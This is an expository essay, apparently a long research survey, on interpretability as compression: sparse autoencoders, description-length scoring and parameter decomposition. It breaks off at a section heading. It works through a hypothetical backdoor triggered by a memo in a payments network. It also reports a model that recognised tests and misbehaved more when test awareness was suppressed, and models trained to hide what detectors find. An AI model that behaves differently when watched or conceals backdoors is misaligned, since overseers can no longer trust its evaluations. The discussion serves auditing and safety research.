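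The race rule for COMPAS isn't a counterexample to Fleisher's view. He requires an explanation to contain information about causal patterns, meaning roughly what would happen to the output if someone changed one thing and held the rest fixed. If COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, changing only a defendant's race wouldn't change the score, so the rule fails his test too. He is also strict about explanations that serve as justifications. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because of her income, he requires that her income actually drove the decision.

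Other philosophers hold that understanding requires truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes Jonathan Kvanvig, who describes understanding as factive, like knowledge. Less strict versions of this view allow some false beliefs if the central ones are true. Its defenders can say that an idealised account explains through its true part, and that the false part makes it convenient. For example, a student who learns the gas law comes to understand the true claim that attraction between molecules makes little difference at low pressure. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* similarly interprets Elgin as holding that the falsehoods have only instrumental value.

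A short, inexact account of a network becomes true if it includes the size of its error and the inputs used to measure it, which takes few extra bits. For example, the adding network's logits are not exactly a sum of five cosines, but such a sum accounts for 95% of their variance.

Finding out where the account fails is harder. Physicists know when the gas law fails because they can measure gases at high pressure and compare the law with a better equation. Fleisher admits that LIME and another popular method, SHAP, can rank different features as the most important for the same decision, and that adversaries can fool some methods. For example, greyed-out photographs don't look like real ones, so a system could recognise them and behave differently during probing. Readers also can't rely on feeling that they understand the account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist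 Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift when they don't.

### Laws with exceptions

A similar tradeoff between brevity and truth appears in the philosophy of laws of nature. David Lewis held that the laws are the general statements in the best summary of everything that ever happens, where the best summary is the one that best balances simplicity and informativeness. He required the summary to be true, so a law couldn't have exceptions. In "Lossy Laws" (2001), David Braddon-Mitchell dropped that requirement. A summary that is wrong about a few events may be so much shorter that it is better overall, in which case a law could have exceptions.

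*Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics* (2017) treats laws as the algorithms in a compression of all empirical data and explains their exceptions as compression artefacts. JPEG compression, for example, adds smudges around sharp edges in a photograph. Likewise, when a short account of a network is wrong about some input, the mistake is in the account. The network is doing the same multiplications and additions as always, not departing from a rule that it normally follows.

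Exceptions are safer to tolerate in a law of nature than in an explanation of a network. If a law of motion failed for one particle in a billion billion, engineers could ignore the failures unless somebody could find those particles and use them. But people choose a network's inputs, and some people will look for inputs where the explanation fails.

### A back door in a payments network

Suppose a bank uses a network to approve or block payments, and an analyst finds that the network nearly always follows the simple rule "block payments of more than £1,000 to a new payee". On last year's 10 million payments, the rule and the network disagree about 100,000, or 1%. All of these are between £900 and £1,100, where the network's decision also depends on other details. This error is harmless for most purposes, because the bank doesn't much care whether a particular payment of £1,020 goes through.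 The analyst can also warn readers that the rule is unreliable between £900 and £1,100.

Now suppose that an employee who helped train the network planted a back door that makes the network approve any payment with the memo K7qX2vdR. No customer entered that memo last year, so the back door added nothing to the average error. But if a thief who knows about the back door sends a thousand payments of £50,000 each to new payees, the rule wrongly predicts that the network will block them all, and the thief gets £50 million.

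More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped. If an account makes no mistakes on n inputs drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such inputs is below about 3/n. Ten million payments without a mistake outside the £900 to £1,100 band would therefore show that the rule fails there on fewer than about three in ten million payments like last year's, but the thief's payments aren't like last year's. Trying random memos wouldn't work either, because there are about 218 trillion strings of eight letters and digits, and going through them all at a million a second would take nearly seven years.

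The shortest two-part code can also leave out the back door. In Python, the analyst can add the back door to the rule by writing ` or memo=="K7qX2vdR"`, which takes 20 characters, or 160 bits. The analyst can instead leave the rule alone and list the payments it gets wrong. Outside the £900 to £1,100 band, naming one payment takes about 23 bits, and naming several takes slightly less per payment.

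| Payments in the data that used the back door | Bits to list them as exceptions | Bits to add the back door to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 160 |
| 1 | 23 | 160 |
| 7 | 150 | 160 |
| 8 | 171 | 160 |
| 50 | 948 | 160 |

Describing the back door shortens the total only if it appears at least eight times. If the thief has tested it once, the shortest description is the original rule with one unexplained exception, and if nobody has used it, the shortest description leaves out the back door.

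An auditor who worries about back doors therefore has to consider more than length and average error. She could estimate the expected loss. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that somebody planted a back door worth £50 million, the expected loss is £50,000, however well the rule fits last year's payments. That probability is her own judgement, based on the bank's employees and security. Alternatively, she could ask for a limit on the worst-case error over every payment a thief could send, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average error.

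The rule can be useful to her even though it leaves out the back door. If the bank runs the rule alongside the network and holds every payment on which they disagree, it will stop the thief's first £50,000. But it will also hold the 100,000 borderline payments, about 270 a day. The bank could avoid this by ignoring disagreements on payments between £900 and £1,100. The thief could then keep his payments at £1,100, but he would need more than 45,000 of them to steal £50 million. The amount of error the bank can tolerate in the rule depends on how many false alarms its staff can investigate.

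### Inputs unlike the tested ones

An explanation can also fail when the inputs change, even if no opponent chose them. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) collect examples in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron (a single unit) in the language model BERT, and found a clear pattern. On a different collection of sentences, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind reported a months-long effort to find the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

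Test inputs can also differ from real ones by being recognisable as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers intend. The rate had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%. An account in which the model never misbehaves would have been right about every original test but possibly wrong about ordinary use. Nanda notes that the subtraction could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour if the direction also represented other concepts, though he doesn't think that happened here.

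### Can people read an account of a large network?

Researchers disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about how much any account of the largest models must leave out. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of advanced models take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce a model's behaviour to a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which for a one-terabyte model would be a billion times shorter. If that were possible, they add, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They think that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and that a short account would lose those cases. They think this matters for safety because risks often arise in unusual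 cases.

This is a good argument against expecting one paragraph to explain everything a model does. But people can use much longer accounts, such as aircraft manuals, by looking up the part they need, and an account of one behaviour doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from high-level properties, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing molecules, and looking for patterns across many neurons that researchers can use to make a model more honest, for example. Those patterns also leave out unusual cases, so the objection about unusual cases applies to this approach too.

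Nanda, who led the work on the adding network, runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarised his later view by saying that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". In his own post, Nanda is a little more cautious, describing near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach" without ruling it out. He suggests that networks have some legible structure that drives most of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. His team is willing to ignore the tail or to put a limit on its effects.

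The team changed course partly because it didn't know what its error figures meant. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured how closely they reproduced a model's activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team asks what a lower but still non-zero error means, and how to convert it into knowledge of what an autoencoder can do. The team now judges methods by practical tasks, such as discovering a goal other researchers have hidden in a model or predicting the effect of changing part of it. An error is then tolerable if the method still does the task. But a task can detect only the failures its designers thought of. The post gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it should lie. The detector would do well on a test made of such cases but miss more careful deception.

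Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal opinion, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. Switching to a proper debugger may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks that knowing why a safety method works makes it easier to tell whether it will keep working on future systems.

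Gao's evidence of progress is that explanations have become smaller. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and they didn't try to explain the hidden layers between the attention layers. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test an explanation, the group replaces everything outside it with its average value over the model's general training text and checks that the behaviour remains. Averages over examples of the task could carry information about the task. However, these results come from new models that the group trains to have few connections, and Gao only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding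 "might not even be possible".

One reader argued under Gao's post that no person can hold all the detail in a large model, but that answering even a single question perfectly would require it, because hidden structure anywhere in the model could make the answer wrong. With the back door in the payments network, for example, an analyst could understand exactly how the network handles amounts and payees and still be wrong about what it will approve, because she hasn't checked the memo. Another reader thought ambitious work was still worth doing because practical methods may stop working once developers train models against them, which can teach the models to hide whatever the methods detect.

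Nanda's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and much of the disagreement is about how to divide researchers' time. A later post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that methods that look inside a model take extra resources but must compete with methods that don't, so researchers keep the ones that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The company Goodfire says in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that it can build advanced systems people can understand, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

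Even a small network can be hard to understand. A January 2026 post that links to Gao's is titled "AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters". At 32 bits each, 1,500 weights take 48,000 bits, which a person could read in about six minutes at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume.

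## Scoring short accounts of a network's activations

Since 2023, researchers who describe a language model's activations have mostly used sparse autoencoders. Some have also counted the bits in the resulting descriptions, and their results show how description length performs as a score on a real model.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

For each word-piece it reads, the language model GPT-2 small passes a list of 768 numbers from one layer to the next. The numbers are hard to interpret individually because one number often reflects several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list by adding up entries from a dictionary of far more than 768. Each entry, called a direction, is a fixed list of 768 numbers that the autoencoder can add in any amount.

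The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix to get a score for every entry. It then sets most of the scores to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. The scores that remain are the strengths of the active entries. The decoder multiplies each active entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x, d₁ is the direction of entry 1, f₁ is its strength, D is the number of entries and b is a fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimise

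‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) grows with the number or strength of the active entries, and λ sets its weight. Designs that keep exactly k entries don't need S(f). After training, researchers read the texts on which an entry is active and try to describe what the texts have in common.

If researchers judge autoencoders only by sparsity and reconstruction, wider dictionaries have an unfair advantage. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-entry dictionary can describe a blue square with two active entries, "blue" and "square", while a nine-entry dictionary, with one entry for each combination, needs only one. The nine-entry dictionary is therefore sparser and just as accurate, but it does not show that the network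 treats colour and shape separately.

In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every possible list of activations would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active entry but reveal nothing about the structure of the activations, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They also think it unfair to compare the reconstruction errors of dictionaries of different sizes, because choosing k entries from a larger dictionary conveys more information.

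### Counting the bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed description length as a score that accounts for dictionary size. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a network's activations to within some tolerance. She sends the decoder once, and then the active dictionary entries and their strengths for each word-piece. This is a two-part code, with the decoder as the model. The rule is to choose the autoencoder with the shortest total message among those that stay within the tolerance. The tolerance can limit either the reconstruction error or the rise in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

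For one word-piece, the message takes at most about

L0 × (B + log2 D)

bits, where L0 is the average number of active entries and B is the number of bits for one strength. The log2 D bits say which entry is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a publicly available autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 25,000 entries, about 65 of them active at a time. They allow 7 bits per strength. Naming an entry takes log2(25,000) = 14.6 bits, so each active entry costs 21.6 bits, and 65 of them cost 1,405 bits.

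They compare this with two extremes. In one, Alice skips the autoencoder and sends all 768 activations at 7 bits each. In the other, she uses a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 word-pieces, so only one entry is active at a time.

| What Alice sends for one word-piece | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| The autoencoder's active entries | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
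| One entry for the whole text | 7 + 128 × 15.6 | about 2,006 |

They print 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the length of the entry's name by 7 instead of adding 7. The autoencoder has the shortest message either way.

They call the comparison slightly unfair because the autoencoder leaves out 7% of the variance in the activations, while the alternatives leave out nothing. The difference is larger than "slightly" suggests. If Alice may also leave out 7%, information theory guarantees that some code can send the 768 numbers in at most

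768 × ½ × log2(1/0.07) ≈ 1,470 bits

on average. The autoencoder's message can be shorter than 1,405 bits too, since Bob doesn't need the entries in any particular order, and dropping the order saves about 300 bits. That leaves roughly 1,100 bits against 1,470, so the autoencoder's message is about a quarter shorter at the same error, not nearly four times shorter. Both figures are upper limits, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

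### Who pays for the dictionary

The formula leaves out the decoder, which has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore these bits because Alice sends the decoder only once, however many activations follow. The decoder adds only 0.15 bits per word-piece when spread over a billion word-pieces, but about 1,540 bits when spread over 100,000, which is more than the message for each word-piece.

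Ignoring the decoder is safe only if its size stays fixed while the data grow. Suppose Alice has activations for a billion word-pieces and builds a dictionary with a separate entry for each one. Naming an entry takes 30 bits and giving its strength takes 7, so her message is 37 bits per word-piece, compared with 1,405 for the autoencoder. But each entry is a list of 768 numbers that she uses only once, and sending it takes 6,144 bits. This dictionary scores worse than the autoencoder only if its size is counted, or if Alice has to describe activations that weren't in the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend measuring the error on new data when the data set is small.

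Later work disagrees about this cost. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the autoencoder's parameters as shared infrastructure and counts only the message. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) builds a charge for the dictionary into training, with the objective

‖X − DR‖² + λ₁‖R‖₁ + Σ ‖r_k‖_∞

where X holds the activations, D the dictionary and R the strengths, with one row r_k for each entry. The last term adds up the greatest strength that each entry ever reaches. It is zero for an entry that is never active, and an entry costs the same whether it reaches its greatest strength once or a thousand times. In terms of bits, the three parts correspond to the cost of the corrections, the cost of the active entries and the cost of having each entry in the dictionary.

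People have to learn what the dictionary's entries mean. If each entry has a 60-character label, the labels for 25,000 entries come to 12 million bits, or about a day of non-stop reading at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. Reading the labels for 16 million entries would take nearly two years, yet the message would hardly get longer, since naming an entry would take 24 bits instead of 14.6.

### Understanding entries one at a time

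A short message can still be unreadable. Alice could compress the activations further with a complicated nonlinear decoder, in which the effect of each number depends on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call independent additivity. If z is the set of active entries and e(z) is the explanation of it, they require

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

so that explaining the entries separately and putting the explanations together explains the whole. For explanations in words, "adding" can mean stringing adjectives together, as in "the big blue bouncy ball". Without this condition, a reader might have to learn how entries interact, and 25,000 entries form about 312 million pairs. An ordinary autoencoder meets the condition because its decoder only adds directions. But this is a fact about the decoder. The network's later layers may still respond to two directions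 together in a way that nobody could predict from their effects separately.

The condition also affects the count, because Alice must encode each entry separately and add up the lengths. If she knows how often each entry is active, an entry active a fraction p of the time takes H(p) bits on average, where H is the function from Dennett's example. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this count to analyse feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general entry with several specific ones. Some splits are useful, but others waste entries, as when an autoencoder learned dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts.

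In their example, two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have two entries, for A and B, or three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The following table covers the case where A and B are each present 10% of the time.

| How often both are present | Dictionary | Average number of active entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as if by chance | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
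| 1%, as if by chance | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 5% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 5% | A only, B only, both | 0.15 | 0.859 |

The three-entry dictionary scores better on sparsity in both cases, but it scores better on description length only when A and B often occur together. This seems sensible, because "blue square" is worth an entry if blue things are usually square.

The two dictionaries describe the same four situations, so a sender who encoded each situation as a whole would need the same number of bits with either. The lengths differ only because Alice encodes entries separately. The result also depends on the features having no strengths. Suppose each active entry has a strength that takes 7 bits to send, and one strength can serve for both features when they occur together. Splitting then gives a shorter description even when A and B are unrelated, at 2.28 bits against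 2.34, because Alice never has to send a second strength. Description length therefore protects against splitting less than the example suggests.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also discuss features that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "bird". An ordinary autoencoder favours separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", since at most one of them is active at a time. A sender can save bits by first stating whether there is an animal and then, only if there is, whether it is a bird. If 20% of word-pieces concern animals and half of those concern birds, this takes 0.922 bits per word-piece instead of 0.938. The average number of active entries rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so a researcher who looked only at sparsity would reject the hierarchy.

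To test the rule on real data, they trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits. They compared only those with the same error on test images (a mean squared error of 0.0150), and found that about 5 bits were enough to record each strength. In narrow dictionaries with many active entries, the entries were small fragments of digits, and most of the bits encoded their strengths. In very wide dictionaries with few active entries, the entries looked like whole digits from the data, and most of the bits identified which entries were active. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its entries looked like pen strokes that appeared in several digits.

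This is good evidence that the shortest description can also be one that people find natural. But the autoencoders described images, not a network's activations, and people already know that writers make digits out of strokes. For a language model's activations, we usually have no such independent check. The rule also takes a lot of computation to apply, since it requires training a set of autoencoders and then choosing one. Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that the description started to get longer at about the width where many entries were never active. Checking for inactive entries would take less computation, but they didn't test this signal systematically.

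### What the reconstruction loses

Counting bits measures the length of an account but not how much of the network's behaviour it preserves. The simplest measure of what is lost is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction leaves out. This measure counts errors of the same size equally, though some may have little effect on the network's output and others a large one. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and measured how much worse it predicted the next word-piece.

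Other researchers had reported this rise in loss as a percentage, where 0% means doing no better than setting the activations to zero and 100% means matching the original model. On this scale the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4, scored 98.2%. Even a poor reconstruction scores well, because setting a whole layer's activations to zero wrecks a language model. If a model's loss is 2 in natural logarithms and setting the activations to zero raises it to 12, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18. That increase typically cuts the probability the model gives to the right next word-piece by 16%.

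Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss. For GPT-4 with the reconstruction substituted, this was about 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The two figures describe the same substitution, but the lower one is more informative because the last small improvements in a language model's loss take most of the computing power. The 10% figure doesn't mean that the autoencoder captures 10% of GPT-4's knowledge. It also covers only one layer, and it is calculated from the autoencoder's own numbers, whether or not anyone can say what the entries mean.

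Gao and colleagues separately tested explanations of the entries in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. A program wrote simple text patterns to predict when each entry would be active. They then replaced the entries' real strengths with these predictions and ran the model on the result. The model did better than it would have if they had explained only its knowledge of pairs of adjacent word-pieces, and wider, sparser autoencoders did better still. This is a modest result, but the test is demanding because it penalises explanations that are too broad as well as too narrow. An earlier scoring method had given a high score to the explanation "stop" for an entry that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

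### The unexplained remainder

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, measured as a share of the error from always predicting the average activations. With n entries, k of them active, it is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second stays the same. With 128 active entries, the second part is about 18%. At 16 million entries the formula gives a total error of about 23%, and doubling the dictionary would lower it by less than one percentage point. Halving the first part would take about 23 times as many entries. If the formula holds for wider dictionaries than anyone trained, no dictionary could bring the error below about 18% at that sparsity. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations might contain other kinds of structure,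 or unstructured noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using autoencoders for two open models from Google and one from Meta. They fitted a linear formula to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activations, using 150,000 of about 247,000 activations, and tested it on the rest. The formula typically predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same word-pieces as smaller ones.

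The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of the Google models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the number of active entries was fixed, even as the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude. In some other layers it fell a little. Engels and colleagues think the unpredictable part contains fewer of the simple directions that a larger dictionary could still pick up. When they trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part did only slightly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. The unpredictable part also contributed to the rise in the language model's loss, roughly in proportion to its size.

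They also tried to reduce the remainder. Choosing the active entries more slowly and carefully lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Autoencoders for earlier parts of the network predicted at most about 10% of the error.

Half of the error can be predicted from the original activations, but Bob doesn't have those, so the prediction doesn't shorten Alice's message. If he needs the activations exactly, Alice has to send corrections for the whole error or add something to the dictionary that captures the predictable part. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small channel that is always active.

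### Choosing a dictionary since 2025

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain a fixed set of a network's true features, as researchers had once hoped. They used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. When they added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing something. Others made it worse until the researchers removed similar entries that were already there. Some of the entries that had made it worse resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were combinations, like "blue square".

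They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke down an entry for "Einstein" into entries such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that entries are often not basic units, that larger dictionaries are unlikely to fix this, and that the choice of size is subjective. They recommended trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that researchers choose the width of a dictionary, which is different from the unknown number of features in the network.

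Description length would replace this judgement with a calculation, but the answer depends on the amount of text as well as on the network. Suppose that three general entries together can stand in for "Einstein". Each takes about 10 bits to name and 7 for its strength, or 51 bits in all. A rare entry for Einstein alone takes about 21 bits to name and 7 for its strength, so it saves 23 bits each time he comes up. Storing its direction takes 6,144 bits once, so the entry shortens the total description after about 270 mentions. With ten times as much text, names that are a tenth as common become worth an entry too. The dictionary that gives the shortest total description therefore keeps growing with the data, although the network hasn't changed.

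Good reconstruction also doesn't show that a dictionary is the right one. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 training runs on synthetic data recovered the whole known dictionary, despite near-perfect reconstruction. The runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings under the main procedure, so other settings may work better. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared five methods, each with about 32 active entries, on real activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The method with the best reconstruction accounted for 96% of the variance but scored lowest, at 0.51, on one measure of agreement between dictionaries from different random starting points. The method with the worst reconstruction, at 84%, scored highest, at 0.82. On a second measure of agreement, the two methods were much closer, at 0.84 and 0.90 respectively.

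Some splitting may come from assuming that each concept is a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use dictionaries whose entries are blocks of several directions that switch on together. A block can represent a concept that varies, such as the orientation of a curve. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found many separate neurons and autoencoder entries for curves at different angles, but Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers all the angles.

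They compared blocks with ordinary dictionary entries by adding up the bits needed, for each list of activations, to name the active blocks or entries, send the numbers that go with them, correct the error down to a set tolerance, and send a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on naming. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192, with four directions in each, takes about 164 bits, while naming any 64 active directions out of 32,768 takes about 664. Larger blocks also leave less error to correct but add more numbers to send. On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, the total was smallest with two to four directions per block at every dictionary size they tried. When they allowed up to 16 directions per block, the blocks used only about three on average.

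Reconstruction couldn't have settled this, because it improves whenever the blocks or the dictionary get larger. To justify their error tolerance, Fel and colleagues made the activations progressively coarser. They found that DINOv3's features still worked for classifying images with 20% of the variance missing, while estimating depth needed an error of no more than about 10%. The results for description length held at both error levels. They haven't shown the same for language models. In their synthetic test, blocks recovered 93 to 97% of each hidden factor and an ordinary autoencoder recovered 53%, but the data was built from the kind of structure that blocks assume.

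A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that also describes how one set of activations leads to the next. Researchers train it to reproduce a hidden layer's output from the layer's input, using a sparse dictionary whose entries each link something in the input to something in the output. Leask and colleagues cite work by Dunefsky and colleagues, who used transcoders to trace how GPT-2 computes that a later year must be greater than an earlier one. The same formula counts the bits for a transcoder's active entries. But a transcoder imitates the layer, which may compute its outputs in another way.

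## Scoring short accounts of a network's weights

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem, which transcoders have, because it splits the network's own weights into parts instead of imitating a layer. We can then explain what the network did with one input by listing the parts it needed.

### The 2025 methods

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the first method of this kind, based on the minimum description length principle. Describing a network unit by unit would be accurate but needlessly long, so they looked for pieces that the network uses only some of the time. If a network has learned that the sky is blue, the weights that store this fact may lie in several layers, but together they would form one piece. Removing that piece shouldn't affect answers that don't depend on the fact.

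Each piece in the method is a complete set of weights, the same size as the network's own. Training adjusts the pieces to meet three requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, the few most important ones must reproduce the network's output on each input, and each piece must be simple. A simple piece involves few layers, and its weights within a layer are the sum of a few products of a column and a row. The first requirement is stricter than matching the network's outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs, so pieces that add up to the swapped weights don't meet it.

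The method recovered known mechanisms in tiny networks but was impractical for larger ones. Each piece was as large as the network, so a hundred pieces needed a hundred times as much memory. Researchers had to choose in advance how many pieces would be active, and only a narrow range of settings gave the right answer. The method also ranked pieces by gradients, which measure how the output responds to a slight change in a piece and can give a very poor estimate of the effect of removing it.

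Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made each part the product of one column and one row in a single weight matrix, which takes far less memory. They also stopped fixing the number of active parts. Small extra networks estimate an importance g for each part on each input, from 0 (the part can be removed) to 1 (the part is necessary). Training multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A further penalty pushes every g towards 0, so a part keeps a high g only if removing it would change the output.

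They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and recovers them. Given 20 parts, the method used five, one for each input, and shrank the rest to almost nothing. Another network has 50 hidden units and computes a simple function of each of 100 inputs. The method split the weights leading into the hidden units into 100 parts, one per input, but found that the network always used the weights leading out of them as a single block.

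The first method had also split that outgoing block into about 100 pieces, which the 2025 follow-up attributes to a badly chosen number of active pieces. But the new method split the block the same way when the penalty on importance was too high. Later work largely fixed this by changing how the training handled importances near zero. A preference for short accounts can therefore produce divisions that the network doesn't have. Researchers noticed these cases only because they could work out the right answer independently.

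### Four requirements and five penalties

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to a whole language model and added an adversary that looks for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded parts. Training enforces the method's four requirements with five penalties.

| Requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the weights | squared difference between the weights and the sum of the parts |
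| Each input needs few parts | the importances, each raised to a power p, added up |
| The network works without any combination of unneeded parts | change in the output when random amounts of them are missing |
| | change in the output when an adversary chooses the amounts |
| Each part is simple | an extra charge on parts that many inputs need |

They measure the change in the output by KL divergence. If P holds the probabilities that the original model gives to each possible next word-piece and Q holds those of the altered model, the divergence is

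D(P, Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence from the original model to the altered one is the average extra code length from encoding the original model's choices with the altered model's probabilities. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it corresponds to the corrections in a two-part code.

For the first requirement, the method calculates a remainder, the original weights minus the sum of the parts. It treats the remainder as unneeded on every input, so training penalises the parts if removing the remainder changes the output. The power p in the second penalty falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, an importance of 0.01 adds about 0.16 to the penalty, so pushing small importances all the way to zero lowers the penalty noticeably.

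The third requirement is about mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose part A raises a logit by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unneeded parts together could label A and B as unneeded. But removing only one of them shifts the logit by 5, so the stricter test counts both as needed. It also rules out the lookup table with one made-up part per input. To run the test, the method multiplies each part by

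m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can take any strength. Since nobody can check every combination, training tries random values of r and also has an adversary adjust them, step by step, to change the output as much as possible.

The two tests can give very different results. For example, suppose a network has 1,000 unneeded parts, of which 500 each raise a logit by 0.1 and 500 each lower it by 0.1. With all of them present, the effects cancel. Random values of r shift the logit by about 0.7 on average, but an adversary who removes only the parts that lower it can raise it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues found that parts trained without an adversary could do worse than random guessing when tested with one.

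The same example shows that requiring a perfect score against the adversary may be too strict. If the small effects are only noise from parts that the network isn't really using, a useful short account should leave them out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a test batch, so it can't tailor them to the noise in one text and has to find flaws that affect many. They have in mind someone who edits a model by removing the parts it needs only for biology. That person needs the model to keep working on other subjects and is unlikely to hit, by accident, a combination that spoils one text.

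The fifth penalty is needed because one column and one row can do two unrelated jobs. The second penalty doesn't favor separating the jobs, since each input needs one part either way. For each part, the fifth penalty adds roughly the number of times that inputs need it, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that number. The logarithm is 16.6 for a part needed 100,000 times and 15.6 for each of two parts needed 50,000 times, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty by one unit per use.

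Bushnaq and colleagues justify the penalty by counting bits. Rounding a part's numbers causes a small error each time the network uses the part, so frequently used parts must be stored more precisely. If the divergence grows with the square of the rounding error, a part used four times as often needs one more bit per number. The argument assumes that all parts are equally sensitive to rounding, and they say they settled on the formula largely by trial and error.

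### Results on a small language model

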